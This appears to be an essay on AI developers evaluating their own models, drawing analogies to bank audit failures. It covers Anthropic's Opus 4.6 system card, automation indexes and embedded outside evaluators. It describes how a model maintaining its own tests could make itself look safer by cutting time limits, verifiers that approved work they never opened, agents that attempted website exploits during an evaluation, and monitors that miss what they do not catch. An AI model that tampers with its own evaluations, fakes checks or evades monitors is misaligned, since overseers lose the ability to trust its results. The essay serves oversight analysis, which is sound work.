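Staff at Société Générale had too many alerts to telephone the counterparty about each one. An AI agent could ask the counterparty every time. Waites's system drafted, checked and revised a document for an average of $0.29, and at that price a company can afford to check every item, even with few staff. The extra checks help only if they examine new evidence, not the same forged confirmation.

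A signature on a ticket shows that someone approved it, but investigators at the banks had to use emails and interviews to reconstruct what that person had looked at. An AI agent's log lists the files it opened and the commands it ran, which is how Kim and colleagues could tell that some of TeamBench's verifiers had approved work without inspecting the evidence. A company can automatically reject any approval from a checker that never opened the work.

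## Developers that use a model to evaluate that model

A company that uses an AI checker can read the checker's logs and plant faults to see how many it finds. The public has no such access to model developers. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI hopes to earn money from releasing a model, and it also trains the model, designs its safety tests, runs most of them, decides what the results mean and publishes them in a report called a system card. Increasingly, the model under test does some of this work too.

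### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, reports that staff were short of time and had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence measurements of its own abilities. It also warned that teams in a hurry might "accept code changes they don't fully understand".

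A model could do this without editing any scores. Suppose a test of dangerous abilities gives the model an hour for each task. If the model is asked to fix a crash in the test and cuts the limit to half an hour, it would fail more tasks and look safer. An honest mistake, like the faulty harness in Sion and April's experiment, would have the same effect.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped maintain the testing infrastructure and analyse the results. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model also argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable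 on complex tasks. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it will get weaker as models improve.

Anthropic divided the work among its staff. Three teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed and criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model needed. Like Barings' internal auditors, the fourth team could criticise but not decide. The chief executive also runs the business that sells the model, so the condition of no joint control fails at the top, as it did under the Treasury Act.

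Anthropic ran every evaluation itself except where it named an outside tester. These testers included the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation scored the model on puzzles that the foundation keeps private. That is closer to a bank confirming a balance than any evaluation Anthropic could produce alone.

Anthropic also lowered three published scores in the month after the release, because better detection software had found cheating that the first version missed. On a web-search benchmark, one score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The changes were tiny, but they made Anthropic's own results look worse. Allfirst never went back and corrected the exchange rates that John Rusnak had supplied.

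A more important judgment was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the threshold for extra safeguards under the company's policy. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that used to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. A larger survey would narrow that uncertainty but would not correct for attitudes the staff shared, such as confidence in their employer. Anthropic accepted that the judgment was difficult and subjective, and prepared the sabotage report to the standard that crossing the threshold would have required.

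According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of third-party notes on the model, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as a grader when testing its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. An older model that grades a newer one cannot rig the test in its own favour, but it may share the newer model's errors and be easier to fool. Later system cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI also cover overclaiming, which matters here because a model that analyses its own test results is reporting on its own work.

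### The developers' reasons and the critics' objections

Developers hand this work to models largely because people can't keep up with it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the limit on software output.

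Developers also have information that outsiders lack. Anthropic argues that publishing all of it would help malicious actors and reveal commercial secrets. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but it is not a reason to have the developer's own employees check the evidence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the Opus 4.6 card consisted of "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days. He also quoted the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the same card, argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity and then largely dismissed it.

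Readers learned from the disclosure that the model had changed the test software, but they could not tell from it whether any change had affected a result. With a complete record of those changes, a reviewer who had no part in the release could read the ones that affected scoring and rerun the tests involved, without reading all the code.

### An index of automation, rated by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish figures on how much of its research AI was doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three sets of measurements: AI's share of research and development, the oversight of agents, and the use of computing power.

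The first is the R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

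Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The likely size of the error depends on its direction. If the rater wrongly classed one ordinary task in ten as led by Claude, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. But the same rater would have reported at least 10% in February, when the published figure was below 1%. So a constant bias towards Claude can't explain much of the rise, although a change of rater or of the kind of work might. An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the rater missed a third of the tasks that Claude led, the true figure for August would be 39%, not 26%.

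The oversight figures have a similar weakness. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August. Software checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These figures cover only what the monitors caught, and a monitor that missed every harmful action would have an even lower blocking rate.

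Outsiders have disputed what Anthropic's productivity figures mean. Anthropic had observed a fourfold gain in staff productivity and estimated that the gain would need to be roughly ten times larger, or around fortyfold, before AI progress as a whole doubled in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a gain of about fivefold could be enough if Anthropic's figure measures how much faster people work, in which case a true fourfold gain would already be close to that point. Better ratings of individual tasks would not settle the dispute, which is about the link between faster staff and faster progress.

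Independent estimates also tend to start from the developer's numbers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and calculated that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

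*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Spending figures would be easier to verify than ratings by Claude, because suppliers have their own records of what the company paid them.

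### Where outside reviewers agreed and disagreed

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk documents from February 2026 and reached different verdicts. METR agreed with the sabotage report that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, METR found several of the supporting claims weak and asked for more work on whether the model could tell when someone was testing it.

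METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people's answers to similar surveys had proved unreliable. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's later index at least measures partial automation.

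METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but still objected to the survey. Anthropic's report relied largely on unpublished evidence, and METR saw only part of that evidence, so it could find flaws in the argument more easily than errors in the data.

In a separate test of whole jobs in November, Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks (*Our latest work*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits Anthropic's statement that Claude had not reached full autonomy, though Epoch's work differs from a developer's.

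Outside testing has risks too. Epoch also reported that AI agents attempted exploits on its website in October, during an alignment evaluation run by another organisation. Outside evaluators, like developers, therefore need to limit what the models they test can access.

### Evaluators inside the company

For years, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also shows little about the developer's monitoring, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It tests models for covert misbehaviour and hopes to be one of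 these evaluators, so it has an interest in the proposal.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. METR had tried a limited version of this early in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text.

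Negotiations over publication were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The table shows three of the arrangements that followed in October and November.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Main limits |
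|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff have offices, company laptops and access like that of internal risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve it | A narrow scope, which Anthropic may widen later |
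| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Restrictions on using what employees say |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would at least get a warning, as regulators did when Russell Wasendorf would not let his bank answer them directly.

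Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and OpenAI's choice of partners, who also include METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But he argued that selected access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Who chooses, who pays and who holds the records

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, as Wirecard chose the trustee who vouched for its cash. METR is a better choice than most because it is willing to publish disagreements, but a developer can still decline to renew an arrangement that embarrasses it.

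Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not select its examiners. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks also have more examiners, and wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

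Six people, each taking about eight cases a week, could re-examine all 50 that Anthropic's monitors escalate, but Anthropic has already found those cases. Reading a random sample of the rest would reveal only common failures. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious problem that the monitors had missed, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one. The evaluators could learn more by planting such problems to see whether the monitors catch them. METR has run a stress test of this general kind on OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another.

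Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. This does not prevent them from charging it a fee. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which looked to Mowshowitz like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A check can still be sound when the company under review pays for it, provided the company does not control who does the checking. American national banks, for example, fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency through the fees it charges them, but they do not choose its examiners.

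The developers hold the raw records in all three arrangements. METR can read Anthropic's systems directly, which is much better than receiving a summary, but it still has to learn which systems and training runs exist. Otherwise it may be like an accountant whose client supplies an incomplete list of customers. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, which gives METR some chance of hearing about anything missing.

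The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it without breaking the law. OpenAI said its November agreements fulfilled the accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible, though he considered the access too narrow. A signatory can therefore keep the pledge with a modest review and cite it to reassure the public, as Madoff did with his examinations.

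Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits from 2028. Under this requirement, a developer cannot end the checks because it dislikes the findings. The requirement is less effective if the developer can replace its auditor with a more agreeable one, which a state could prevent by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them. Auditors in 2028 will also depend on the records developers have kept, and on whether the models or the teams seeking a release could have altered those records.
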